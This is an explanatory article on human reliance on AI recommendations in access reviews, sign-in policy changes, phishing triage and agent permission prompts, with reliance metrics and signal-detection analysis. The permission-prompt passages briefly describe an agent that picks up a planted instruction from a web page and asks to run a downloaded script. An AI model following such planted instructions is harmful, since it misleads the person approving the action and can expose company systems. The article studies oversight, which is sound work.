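# How people weigh confident AI advice when deciding who or what gets system access

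## Access decisions and the AI recommendations that accompany them

An access decision settles whether a person or program may use all or part of a computer system. Computers make most of these decisions by checking a password and a list of permissions. But people write and correct those lists and rule on doubtful cases, and they increasingly do so with software recommendations, such as to approve a request, revoke a permission or treat an email as an attack. The recommendation may come from a simple rule, a statistical model or a large language model, an AI system that produces fluent text. How much weight people give it matters because a person or program with access to a system can often read, change or destroy what it holds.

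### Four cases

People tend to keep the system permissions they have collected after they change jobs or finish projects. Periodic access reviews are meant to catch this. In a review, a manager or system owner goes through people's permissions and confirms or revokes each one. Microsoft, whose Entra ID software manages accounts and sign-ins for organisations, gives the example of a cosmetics company. Debby, Irwin and Emily work in the Cosmetics division and belong to a group called Fresh Skin. Phil also belongs to the group but works in Personal Care. The software recommends removing Phil because Phil is far from the other three in the company's reporting structure. That distance is only a reason to check Phil's access. Phil may be on loan to the project, so the reviewer has to decide.

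A change to a sign-in policy affects many people at once. Microsoft's Conditional Access feature lets an administrator set conditions for signing in, such as a second proof of identity. An AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) looks for gaps in these rules and proposes new ones. *What changed on this day* (2025), a log of edits to Microsoft's documentation, lists a proposal to require a secure password change from users whose accounts show a high risk. The agent can create a policy in report-only mode, which records whom the rule would have affected without stopping anyone, and roll it out in phases. Some suggestions draw on security alerts from another Microsoft product. According to *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026), administrators without permission to open those alerts can still act on the suggestion, so they may decide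 without ever seeing the underlying evidence.

Triaging reported emails protects access only indirectly. Suppose an employee forwards a message that appears to come from the payroll office and asks for a password. A security analyst, who may already have an automatic verdict, decides whether the message is an attack. This decision doesn't itself grant or revoke access, but if the analyst marks a real phishing email as harmless, it stays in the other recipients' inboxes, and anyone who enters their password gives the sender access to their account.

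An AI agent uses a permission prompt to ask a person to approve a specific action before taking it. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to fix a failing test, and partway through, the agent might ask to download a script from the internet and run it. If the programmer agrees, the script may run with the programmer's permissions, which can include access to company servers.

### Two errors, one of them silent

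In all of these cases a person can grant what they should refuse, or refuse what they should grant. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, give the distinction a precise form. They sort every pairing of a person and a permission by whether the person holds the permission and whether the person should. A permission that someone holds but should not is excessive; one that someone should hold but does not is missing. The share of excessive permissions among all those that people hold is the false discovery rate:

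false discovery rate = excessive permissions ÷ (excessive + legitimate permissions held)

An access review can only remove permissions, which corrects excessive ones, but each mistaken revocation creates a missing one. Baumer and colleagues therefore define the reviewer's problem as lowering the false discovery rate without lowering balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of needed permissions that people hold and the share of unneeded permissions that they do not hold. Without the requirement to maintain balanced accuracy, a reviewer could succeed by revoking almost everything.

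A reviewer who wrongly revokes a permission hears about it much sooner than one who wrongly approves it. An employee who loses a needed permission cannot work, complains at once, and knows whom to complain to. A wrong approval has no visible effect at first, because the employee just keeps a permission they already had. If it causes harm later, Baumer and colleagues point out, everyone who approved it in earlier rounds shares the responsibility. Revoking a permission also goes against the interests of a real colleague. They suggest these pressures as a likely explanation for why real reviewers approve so much, but did not measure their effect. Participants in their experiment on preselected answers faced none of these pressures and still approved somewhat too often.

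Mistaken revocations are thus more visible than mistaken approvals but less harmful. A mistaken revocation usually interrupts someone's work briefly, whereas a mistaken approval leaves an opening for an attacker for as long as it stands. Reviewers who learn from complaints will therefore learn to revoke less. Sign-in rules and agent permissions produce similar feedback. An overly strict sign-in rule soon fills the help desk's queue while a lax one produces no calls, and a programmer who refuses an agent's request sees the work stop immediately.

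### How little reviewers revoke

Groll's (2025) doctoral dissertation on access management includes a case study of one quarterly access review at a large European company. In the review, 855 reviewers were responsible for 71,464 decisions, an average of about 84 each, covering 10,891 employees and 13 application systems. They kept 67,116 permissions (93.9%), revoked 887 (1.2%), and left 3,461 undecided.

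Baumer and colleagues separately asked ten specialists what share of permissions in mid-sized and large organisations is excessive. The average answer was 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. This figure is an estimate, as nobody checked a sample of companies' permissions against what each job required. Six of the ten were also consultants, whose clients may well have untidier systems than most.

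If the estimate held for the company in the case study, 228 of every 1,000 permissions would be excessive, and the reviewers would revoke 12. Even if all 12 were excessive, 216 of the remaining 988 would be too, so the review would have lowered the false discovery rate from 22.8% to 21.9%.

The two figures are only loosely comparable, so the difference between them is not a rate of wrong approvals. The company reviews its permissions every quarter, so earlier rounds may already have removed the obvious cases, and Groll expected "keep" to dominate because most existing permissions are correct. Still, with a nineteenfold difference, many approvals could be wrong, and the working conditions make that easy to believe. The specialists confirmed difficulties found in earlier research: too many permissions, names and descriptions that reviewers do not understand, and frequent requests to people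 whose real job is something else. Recommendations appeal in these conditions because they are meant to direct a busy manager to the few permissions that deserve a second look.

### What current products put in front of the reviewer

In Microsoft Entra, the administrator who sets up an access review chooses which recommendations the reviewers see. According to Microsoft, one kind recommends denial for anyone who has not signed in during the past 30 days and approval for anyone who has. In reviews of a single application, only use of that application counts. The other kind is the peer comparison that singled out Phil. It recommends denial for people whose average distance from the other group members in the reporting structure is unusually large.

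Both rules can give wrong recommendations for ordinary reasons. Microsoft fixes the last sign-in date when the review opens and does not update it, so the system still recommends denying access to an employee who returns from leave on the second day. After Dadzie (2022) announced the peer comparison for Microsoft in *Introducing Machine Learning based recommendations in Azure AD Access reviews*, one customer replied that 30 days was too short for a reliable denial and that some situations called for 90.

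Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* explains that reviewers can approve or deny access, or choose "Don't know", which leaves the access in place. They can also press a button to accept the recommendations for the people they have selected, or for everyone still awaiting review if they have selected nobody. Administrators can have the recommendations take effect when a reviewer doesn't respond, but Microsoft warns that combining this option with automatic removal could remove all access to a resource.

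Okta, another large supplier of identity software, released a comparable feature to all its customers in August 2026. Okta's *Governance analyzer* describes machine-learning recommendations to approve or revoke access, along with the facts behind them: when the person last used the access, how they obtained it, whether their department or cost centre has changed, and what earlier reviewers decided. If someone's permissions break a separation-of-duties rule, which keeps one person from, say, both creating a supplier and paying it, the software always recommends revoking, regardless of the other facts. Reviewers see all this by default, but administrators can switch it off, according to Okta's *How to Hide or Disable Access Certifications Governance Analyzer Recommendations and Insights*. Okta asks reviewers to treat the output as "a supplement, not a substitute" for their own judgement, and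 disclaims liability for what they do with it.

Using earlier decisions as evidence deserves some suspicion. In Okta's display, a green tick can mean that a reviewer approved the same access last time, so a careless approval can help justify the next one. Because wrong approvals draw no complaints, nothing prompts reviewers to correct the mistake.

SailPoint, a third supplier, leaves the reviewer even less to do. It offers a setting that marks any item with a "thumbs up" recommendation as approved and removes it from the reviewer's open list. Microsoft for a time took the opposite approach with its Access Review Agent, which discussed each case with the reviewer in Teams. According to Microsoft, fixed scoring rules chose between approve and deny, and a language model then wrote the justification. The quality of the writing therefore did not indicate the strength of the case. Microsoft never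 released the agent generally, and after customer feedback it scheduled the trial version for removal on March 27, 2026.

Products also differ in what they require of a reviewer who disagrees with the recommendation. Dadzie described Entra as requiring reviewers to give a reason before submitting a decision that went against the recommendation, but not one that followed it. Microsoft's current instructions describe a more general setting that lets administrators require a reason for approvals and denials, and they include no separate rule for decisions that go against the recommendation. Since July 2026, Okta has let administrators require a reason for revocations only.

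Under the 2022 rule, reviewers had to explain why they wanted to keep an inactive user, which was exactly the kind of case where the software advised removal. Okta's newer option instead makes reviewers explain why they want to revoke access, whatever the software advises, which adds to the social difficulty of revoking it. A compulsory text box also does not guarantee that people think about their decisions. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues that when a review required a note on every permission, one user typed question marks into every box to get past the check.

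A reviewer who disagrees with an AI recommendation may have to justify the decision later. Microsoft lets administrators investigate which reviewers overrode AI recommendations. Overrides are easy to find in the records, while a wrong recommendation that a reviewer accepted looks like any other agreement.

### The reviewer as judge, the software as advisor

Psychologists use judge-advisor experiments to study how people use advice. The judge has to make a decision and receives a recommendation from the advisor. Usually the judge first answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. In an access decision, the reviewer is the judge and the software is the advisor.

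Over-reliance means the judge accepts wrong advice, and under-reliance means the judge rejects correct advice. Neither corresponds neatly to approving too much or too little, because the software can recommend approval or denial.

| Recommendation | Does the person need the access? | Reviewer accepts the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Yes | Correct approval | Under-reliance: wrong revocation |
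| Approve | No | Over-reliance: wrong approval | Correct revocation |
| Deny | No | Correct revocation | Under-reliance: wrong approval |
| Deny | Yes | Over-reliance: wrong revocation | Correct approval |

A manager who approves every item out of habit over-relies on the software when it wrongly recommends approval and under-relies on it when it rightly recommends denial. Pressing that manager to trust the software more would correct only the under-reliance.

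Unlike participants in the laboratory experiments, access reviewers often see the advice before forming their own answer, which affects what the experiments can tell us about access work. The recommendation appears beside the name when the list opens, and someone with 84 items to review has little reason to cover it up and think first. Experimenters use a judge's initial answer to measure how far the advice moved the judge. Without that answer, an approval that follows a recommendation to approve could reflect the advice, the reviewer's own knowledge, or a habit of approving everything, and the decision log looks the same in all three cases.

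Permission prompts differ in another way. The rule that flagged Phil is unaffected by the answer, but an agent that asks to run a script needs approval to continue its task. It often also explains what the script does and why the task requires it. The agent is therefore both an advisor and an interested party, though this doesn't imply a motive or ill will. An agent that has misread its task, or picked up a planted instruction from a web page, will describe the action in terms of that mistaken task, and a person who reads only the description has nothing to check it against.

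## How the weight given to advice is measured

### First estimate, advice, final estimate

Most judge-advisor experiments ask people to estimate a number they are unlikely to know. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate the airline distances between European capitals. Each student first estimated a distance and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an earlier participant's estimate of the same distance and gave a final estimate, which could be their first number, the earlier participant's or any other. A control group also answered twice but saw no advice, so the researchers could separate the effect of advice from that of practice.

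The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that an account still needs its access. The AI's estimate is 80%, and the reviewer settles on 50%. The reviewer has moved 30 of the 60 percentage points between the two estimates, so the weight given to the advice is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. Staying at 20% would give a weight of 0, and moving to 80% would give a weight of 1. The weight can also fall outside this range, as when a reviewer reacts against the advice and drops to 14%, which gives a weight of −0.1.

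The formula works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI says 22% and the reviewer moves from 20% to 26%, the weight is 3, though the advice may not have caused the change. If the AI also says 20%, the formula divides by zero. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had to drop 116 of 2,610 answers for this reason. Advice that matches the first estimate can still have an effect. As Schultze and colleagues point out, people also use advice to confirm an opinion or to share responsibility for a decision, and neither necessarily changes the estimate.

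Results also depend on how researchers average the weights. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played city managers who made forecasts, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, an outside AI assistant or a human expert. Fitting a single weight for each source to all the answers gave 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for each of the others. Calculating each person's average weight and then averaging across people gave 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the outside assistant and 0.44 for the expert. The city's AI therefore had the highest weight by the first method and the lowest by the second.

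The difference arises because each answer counts toward the fitted weight in proportion to the square of the gap between the first estimate and the advice. An answer with a gap of 200 counts a hundred times as much as one with a gap of 20. Both methods are legitimate, but a weight of 0.65 from one study and 0.41 from another may not mean that people behaved differently.

### Why people discount advice, and how much weight is best

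In experiments with human advisors, the average weight given to advice is usually between 0.3 and 0.4. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, because people give their own opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants. Still, according to Schultze and colleagues, two of the field's most robust findings are that people give more weight to better advice and that taking independent, well-meant advice makes them more accurate.

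People may discount advice because they can see their own reasons but not the advisor's. A manager who doubts that an account is still needed may remember its owner leaving the project, but not know what the AI's 80% is based on. People may also discount advice because they believe they are better judges than others. An experiment in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* compared these explanations, and neither adequately accounted for the discounting. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they received identical feedback on past accuracy. Having already committed to an answer may therefore itself lead people to discount advice.

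Discounting advice can also be a sensible precaution. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a doctoral thesis chapter, discusses evolutionary models in which the best response to advice depends partly on whether it is a genuine attempt to help. If an AI agent may have picked up a planted instruction, the programmer using it has good reason to give its explanation less weight than its usual accuracy would justify.

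To judge whether people give advice too little weight, we need to know how much weight is right. Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Averaging two estimates reduces the random error because the two errors partly cancel. If one person overestimates a distance by 40 km and another underestimates it by 20 km, their average is only 10 km too high.

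When one of the two is more accurate, equal weights are no longer ideal. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best weight for estimates that are independent and have no constant bias:

best weight on advice = judge's error variance ÷ (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

The error variance is the average squared error. If it is the same for both, the best weight is 0.5. In their example, the judge's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, so the best weight is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Their model also gives the error variance that remains after other responses to the same advice:

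| Response to the advice | Weight of advice | Error variance of the final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 3.00 |
| Discount it by a typical amount | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Use the best weight | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adopt it | 1 | 1.00 |

In this example, someone who discounts advice by a typical amount gets most of the possible benefit but ends up with nearly twice the smallest achievable error variance. To find the best weight, people need to know who is more accurate and by how much, which they rarely do. A judge who overrated their own relative accuracy threefold would average the two estimates and end up with an error variance of 1.00. Bednarik and Schultze find that, over a sizeable range of mistakes, weighting by a mistaken estimate of relative accuracy still beats both averaging and picking one answer.

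The assumption of independent errors may not hold in access reviews. A manager and a recommendation system may both rely on the date of the last sign-in. If the employee has been on leave, both will err in the same direction, and averaging their estimates will not cancel the error. Soll and Larrick, whose work Bednarik and Schultze build on, found that choosing the more accurate source can beat averaging when the difference in ability is large and easy to see, and more so when both sources share a bias.

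### Ignoring, averaging and adopting

An average weight of 0.5 can describe very different groups. Suppose ten reviewers each start with an estimate of 20% and receive advice of 80%. If all ten average the two numbers, they all finish at 50%. If five ignore the advice and five adopt it, five finish at 20% and five at 80%. The mean weight is 0.5 in both groups, but in the second group half the reviewers would probably revoke the access and half would leave it in place. The second group also gains less accuracy from the advice. If the reviewer's and advisor's errors are independent and each have a variance of 1, averaging reduces the variance to 0.5, while ignoring or adopting the advice leaves it at 1.

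People sometimes decline advice, sometimes adopt it and sometimes compromise. In four experiments by Soll and Larrick, as Bednarik and Schultze report them, people chose either their own estimate or the adviser's in close to half of cases, averaged the two in about 20%, and used some other weighting in more than 30%. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three sets of data and found that the weights in each fell into three clusters. Himmelstein explains this pattern with a two-stage model in which people first decide, with little effort, whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise then make the harder judgement of how far to move.

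In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied a model of this kind to more than 100,000 answers from 49 experiments. Overall, people compromised most often and adopted advice completely relatively rarely. However, both studies and participants varied a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A typical weight of 0.35 is therefore a poor guide to what any one reviewer will do. Schultze (2018) had already observed that researchers understood average advice-taking well but knew little about how individuals differ.

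The same circumstance can also affect the two stages differently. In Fu and Hanaki's experiment, a larger gap between the first answer and the advice made students more likely to use the advice at all, but those who used it moved a smaller share of the way towards it. Averaging over all the students would mix these opposite effects. In one of the datasets Himmelstein reanalysed, which covered distances between capitals, people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it.

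When an organisation tests a new review screen, a rise in the average weight given to advice could mean that reviewers who used to ignore the recommendations now consider them, or that reviewers who used to compromise now copy them. Copying does more damage when a recommendation is wrong, because the final answer includes none of the reviewer's own estimate.

### When the answer is keep or revoke

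Access reviewers rarely write down a probability, so a change of opinion is visible only if it changes the decision. Suppose the reviewer who began at 20% keeps any access that is at least 50% likely to be needed. With a weight of 0.4, the reviewer ends at 44% and revokes the access, just as they would if they gave the advice no weight. With a weight of 0.6, they end at 56% and keep it. Weight of advice cannot measure partial movement when the only answers are keep and revoke, so researchers count decisions instead.

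The simplest count is how often the final decision matches the AI's, but it includes cases where the person would have given that answer anyway. As Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain, this is why some researchers use the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as follows:

switch fraction = decisions switched to match the AI ÷ decisions where the first answer differed from the AI's

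*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also restricts reliance to cases where the person and the AI disagree, defining it as the probability that the person then chooses the AI's answer.

*Knowing About Knowing* gives formulas for two rates that, unlike the switch fraction, depend on whether switching was a good idea. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong.

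In an invented example, two reviewers each judge 100 accounts and then see the AI's recommendations. Each disagrees with the AI on 30 accounts. The AI is right on 20 of these and wrong on 10.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (20 accounts) | 12 | 16 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (10 accounts) | 6 | 2 |
| Switch fraction | 60% | 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% |
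| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 80% |
| Change in correct decisions | +6 | +14 |

The two reviewers switch equally often, but only B can tell good advice from bad. A switches 60% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, yet still makes six more correct decisions than before, because the AI is right in two thirds of their disagreements. A reviewer's results can therefore improve after advice even if the reviewer can't spot the AI's mistakes. A would have gained 10 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation, while B gained 14 by switching selectively.

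Some researchers combine the two rates into one number. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies these measures to advice from language models, divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A scores 1 and B scores 4. A third reviewer who switched to right advice 8% of the time and to wrong advice 2% of the time would also score 4, despite rejecting nearly all of the AI's useful corrections. Reporting both rates avoids this problem, as does reporting d′ with a separate measure of acceptance bias.

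These rates record what people do, which may differ from what they think. According to a definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, people rely on AI appropriately if they can distinguish correct from incorrect advice and also act on the distinction. A reviewer who notices a wrong recommendation but accepts it to avoid having to justify an override meets only the first condition, but is recorded in the same way as a reviewer who didn't notice the error.

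A larger gap is that these measures miss cases where the first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance from such cases, and it counts people as over-reliant only if they abandon a correct answer. But the most worrying mistake in an access review may occur when a manager who approves out of habit follows a wrong recommendation to approve. The manager's answer does not change, so the case counts towards neither rate. In the company that Groll studied, reviewers kept about 94% of permissions, so they would seldom have disagreed with a wrong recommendation to approve. To find out whether such recommendations make wrong approvals more common, researchers need a comparison group that reviews the same permissions without the recommendations.

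All of these measures also assume that the advice is a single answer given at a known moment, which is often not true of a conversation with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a person who agrees with a language model's argument but does not follow its recommendation has relied on it. They suggest tracking how people's positions change from turn to turn, recording whether people check what they are told, and planting errors in controlled studies to see how many people accept them. The last two methods would suit permission prompts, where a researcher could record whether a programmer opened a script before approving it.

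### Advice from algorithms and advice from people

Early research on algorithmic advice produced two findings that are compatible, though they seemed to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, which *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises as people discounting an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, in which people give an algorithm's judgement more weight than a person's. Both can occur because people may favour algorithms at first and then lose faith in one they have watched fail. Fu and Hanaki cite later work in which aversion was stronger for subjective tasks than for objective ones, and in which people relied more on an algorithm when they could make small adjustments to its output.

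Fu and Hanaki's own experiment compared how much weight students gave to advice from ChatGPT and from fellow students. In 2023 and 2024, 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 news articles and estimated what share of each a human had written. Some then saw an estimate from GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and others saw a fellow student's. On average, they gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.59 and fellow students' advice a weight of 0.33. The two sources were almost equally accurate, averaging 0.721 for ChatGPT and 0.719 for students on a scale where 1 is perfect.

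A weight of 0.5 is a reasonable rough benchmark because the students' own first estimates were nearly as accurate as the advice, at about 0.71. By that benchmark, the students gave their peers' advice too little weight and ChatGPT's slightly too much. Much of their apparent appreciation of the algorithm therefore came from not discounting its advice in the usual way. This was a disadvantage when the advice was poor, since poor advice from ChatGPT was less likely to lead to an improvement than poor advice from a fellow student.

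Fu and Hanaki ran more sessions in 2025 with 133 new students and added linguists as advisors. The average weight was 0.55 for the linguists, 0.51 for ChatGPT and 0.32 for students from the earlier sessions. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text had changed since the first sessions. The lower weight for ChatGPT is only weak evidence of a trend, because the students were different and answered the questions about their beliefs at a different point.

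In experiments like this, the advice differs along with its source. Vodrahalli and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by giving people identical advice and changing only the label saying whether it came from an AI or a human. Fu and Hanaki read the study as showing that people were more likely to use advice labeled as coming from an AI. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that people's beliefs changed in similar ways under both labels. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things, since a label could affect whether people respond to advice without much affecting how much their beliefs change overall.

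Other recent results point to small or inconsistent differences. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 study of numerical estimates, cited by Fu and Hanaki, found no systematic tendency to rely more on AI than on peers. In the city manager experiment, the differences between the three sources were not statistically significant when Liu and Sinchaisri averaged by person. Each source also came with its own forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the label.

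People's stated opinions of an advisor are a poor substitute for any of these measurements. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation to charity with either a language model or another person, or received no advice. They rated the AI's advice more highly than the human's, but the amounts they gave did not differ between the three groups. This may be partly because the advisors suggested similar amounts. When they named a figure, the language model suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. Only 64% of those with a human advisor believed they were talking to a person, but the donation result was the same when the researchers looked at that group alone.

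Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, likewise found that people's stated preference for one kind of advisor did not predict whether or how they used its advice. A manager who says in a survey that they distrust the software's recommendations may still follow most of them.

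## Accepting more advice and telling good advice from bad

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations to approve access, and 950 are correct. A reviewer who spots every mistake has an acceptance rate of 95%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses one in twenty at random has about the same rate, but would accept, on average, 47 or 48 of the 50 wrong recommendations.

When nearly all the advice is right, a good reviewer accepts most of it, so a high acceptance rate cannot show over-reliance. If 5% of the advice is wrong, a reviewer who goes from rejecting all the wrong advice to accepting all of it raises their overall rate by only five percentage points, provided they treat correct advice the same way. A low rate isn't evidence of care either, since a reviewer who refuses 200 recommendations may have refused 200 correct ones. Telling good reviewers from poor ones requires separate acceptance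 rates for correct and incorrect advice.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory deals with choices between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain. It separates how well people can tell the possibilities apart from how readily they choose one of them. In airport screening, a standard use of the theory, a security officer judges from an X-ray image how suspicious a bag looks. Bags that contain a knife usually look more suspicious than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The officer has a bag searched if it looks suspicious enough to pass a threshold, called the criterion. With a lower criterion, the officer finds more knives but also stops more harmless bags.

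Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI. Following them, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call it a hit when a person accepts correct advice and a false alarm when a person accepts incorrect advice. Two formulas turn the rates of each into measures of discrimination and acceptance bias:

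d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The same percentage-point change moves z more near 0% or 100%, so going from 88% to 98% raises z more than three times as much as going from 50% to 60%.

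The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that correct and incorrect advice make on the reviewer. It is 0 if the reviewer accepts both equally often. The second, c, measures the reviewer's general tendency to accept or reject advice. It is negative if they tend to accept it, positive if they tend to reject it, and 0 if they accept correct advice exactly as often as they reject incorrect advice.

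Some researchers reverse the labels. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes a way to test how well people work with AI, defines a hit as an error that the person corrects and a false alarm as a true statement that the person changes. This leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c.

Berger and colleagues count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. In these cases, the hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals 100% minus relative self-reliance. Access reviewers often give no first answer, so their rates have to cover all recommendations, and the resulting d′ is not interchangeable with one based only on initial disagreements.

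Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.63, which means they leaned towards rejecting advice. Because the AI was right in most of the disagreements, people would have done better by accepting more of its advice, even if they got no better at spotting its mistakes.

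### Two reviewers and the cost of their mistakes

In the following invented example, two reviewers see the same 1,000 recommendations to approve access. The last column shows what happens if the organisation accepts every recommendation without review.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 950) | 931 (98%) | 855 (90%) | 950 (100%) |
| Incorrect recommendations accepted (of 50) | 43 (86%) | 20 (40%) | 50 (100%) |
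| d′ | 0.97 | 1.53 | – |
| c | −1.57 | −0.51 | – |
| Decisions that are right | 93.8% | 88.5% | 95.0% |
| Cost if a wrong acceptance costs 20 times a wrong rejection | 879 | 495 | 1,000 |

For A, z(98%) is 2.05 and z(86%) is 1.08, which gives a d′ of 0.97. B discriminates better but makes almost twice as many mistakes, because B rejects 95 correct recommendations and A only 19. The AI alone is right more often than either reviewer, so an organisation that cared only about accuracy would use neither. Correct recommendations outnumber incorrect ones by 19 to 1, so a reviewer improves accuracy only by rejecting incorrect advice more than 19 times as often as correct advice. A rejects incorrect advice only 7 times as often, and B only 6 times.

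But a wrong acceptance here is a mistaken approval, which usually does more harm than a mistaken revocation. If a wrong rejection does 1 unit of harm and a wrong acceptance does 20, A's mistakes do 43 × 20 + 19 = 879 units of harm and B's do 20 × 20 + 95 = 495. B is the better reviewer whenever a wrong acceptance does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. The figure of 20 is invented too, and an organisation would have to estimate its own. It would also need a separate calculation for recommendations to deny access, where accepting wrong advice is usually the less harmful mistake.

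How strict a reviewer should be depends on both the costs and the number of errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best criterion, which in this example (counting only the costs of mistakes) becomes:

threshold for rejecting = (correct ÷ incorrect recommendations) × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a wrong acceptance) = (950 ÷ 50) × (1 ÷ 20) = 0.95

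The reviewer should reject a recommendation if the evidence they see is at least 0.95 times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. Errors are 19 times rarer than correct advice, but accepting an error costs 20 times as much as rejecting correct advice, so the reviewer should hardly lean either way. If A used this threshold but got no better at telling good advice from bad, A would accept about 67% of the correct recommendations and 29% of the incorrect ones. A's cost would fall from 879 to about 610, but only 67% of A's decisions would be right, and A would still do worse than B does now.

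### Rare errors make reviewers less watchful

People who search for something rare tend to miss it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from studies of people searching images for targets such as tumours or weapons. In each comparison, targets appeared in 40–60% of the images in one condition and in at most 30% in the other. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that nothing was there, but their d′, a measure of how well they could tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

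The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that, when targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens people's expectation of finding nothing. Complaints about wrong revocations similarly push access reviewers toward leaving access in place.

Sorting email resembles access work, such as judging whether a colleague still needs a database, more closely than looking for a tumour does. According to *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of research on how attackers deceive people, attackers have the advantage when attacks are infrequent. The review describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which three groups sorted emails, of which 20%, 5% or 1% were malicious, depending on the group.

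Reviewers can reasonably accept advice more readily when errors are rare. This follows from the formula for the best criterion if wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally harmful. It becomes dangerous when a wrong acceptance is much more harmful than a wrong rejection, and more accurate software could increase the danger by giving reviewers even less practice at finding errors.

### Why an ordinary log cannot measure over-reliance

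Rare errors are also hard to study. In the access review that Groll described, reviewers had about 84 decisions each. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, a typical reviewer would see about four wrong ones. If the reviewer accepted two of those, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 50%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% to 93%, which is too wide to show whether the reviewer is good or bad at rejecting wrong recommendations.

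A perfect record proves little as well. If a reviewer accepts none of n wrong recommendations, the upper 95% limit on their false-alarm rate is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger samples, this limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. With four wrong recommendations the limit is 53%, and with ten it is 26%. Getting it below 10% takes 29 wrong recommendations and no slips. The reviewer would have to work through about 580 recommendations to meet that many if 5% are wrong, and about 2,900 if 1% are wrong.

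Comparing two reviewers takes still more data. In the invented example, B's hit rate is accurate to within about 2 percentage points because it is based on 950 cases, but B's false-alarm rate is based on only 50 and is accurate to within about 14. The difference between B's d′ and A's is 0.56, plus or minus 0.60. So even after 1,000 recommendations each, we could be sure that A accepts more wrong advice, but not quite sure that B is better at telling right advice from wrong. With 100 wrong recommendations each and the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 0.45, which would be small enough to show that B is better.

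All of this assumes that someone knows which recommendations were wrong. An ordinary log records only what the AI recommended and what the reviewer decided.

### Planting errors

The usual solution is to plant cases with known answers. For an access review, a researcher might insert a recommendation to approve payroll access for someone whose job clearly rules it out, and set up the system so that accepting it grants no access. Planting 29 errors gives the researcher as many wrong cases as 580 ordinary recommendations with a 5% error rate.

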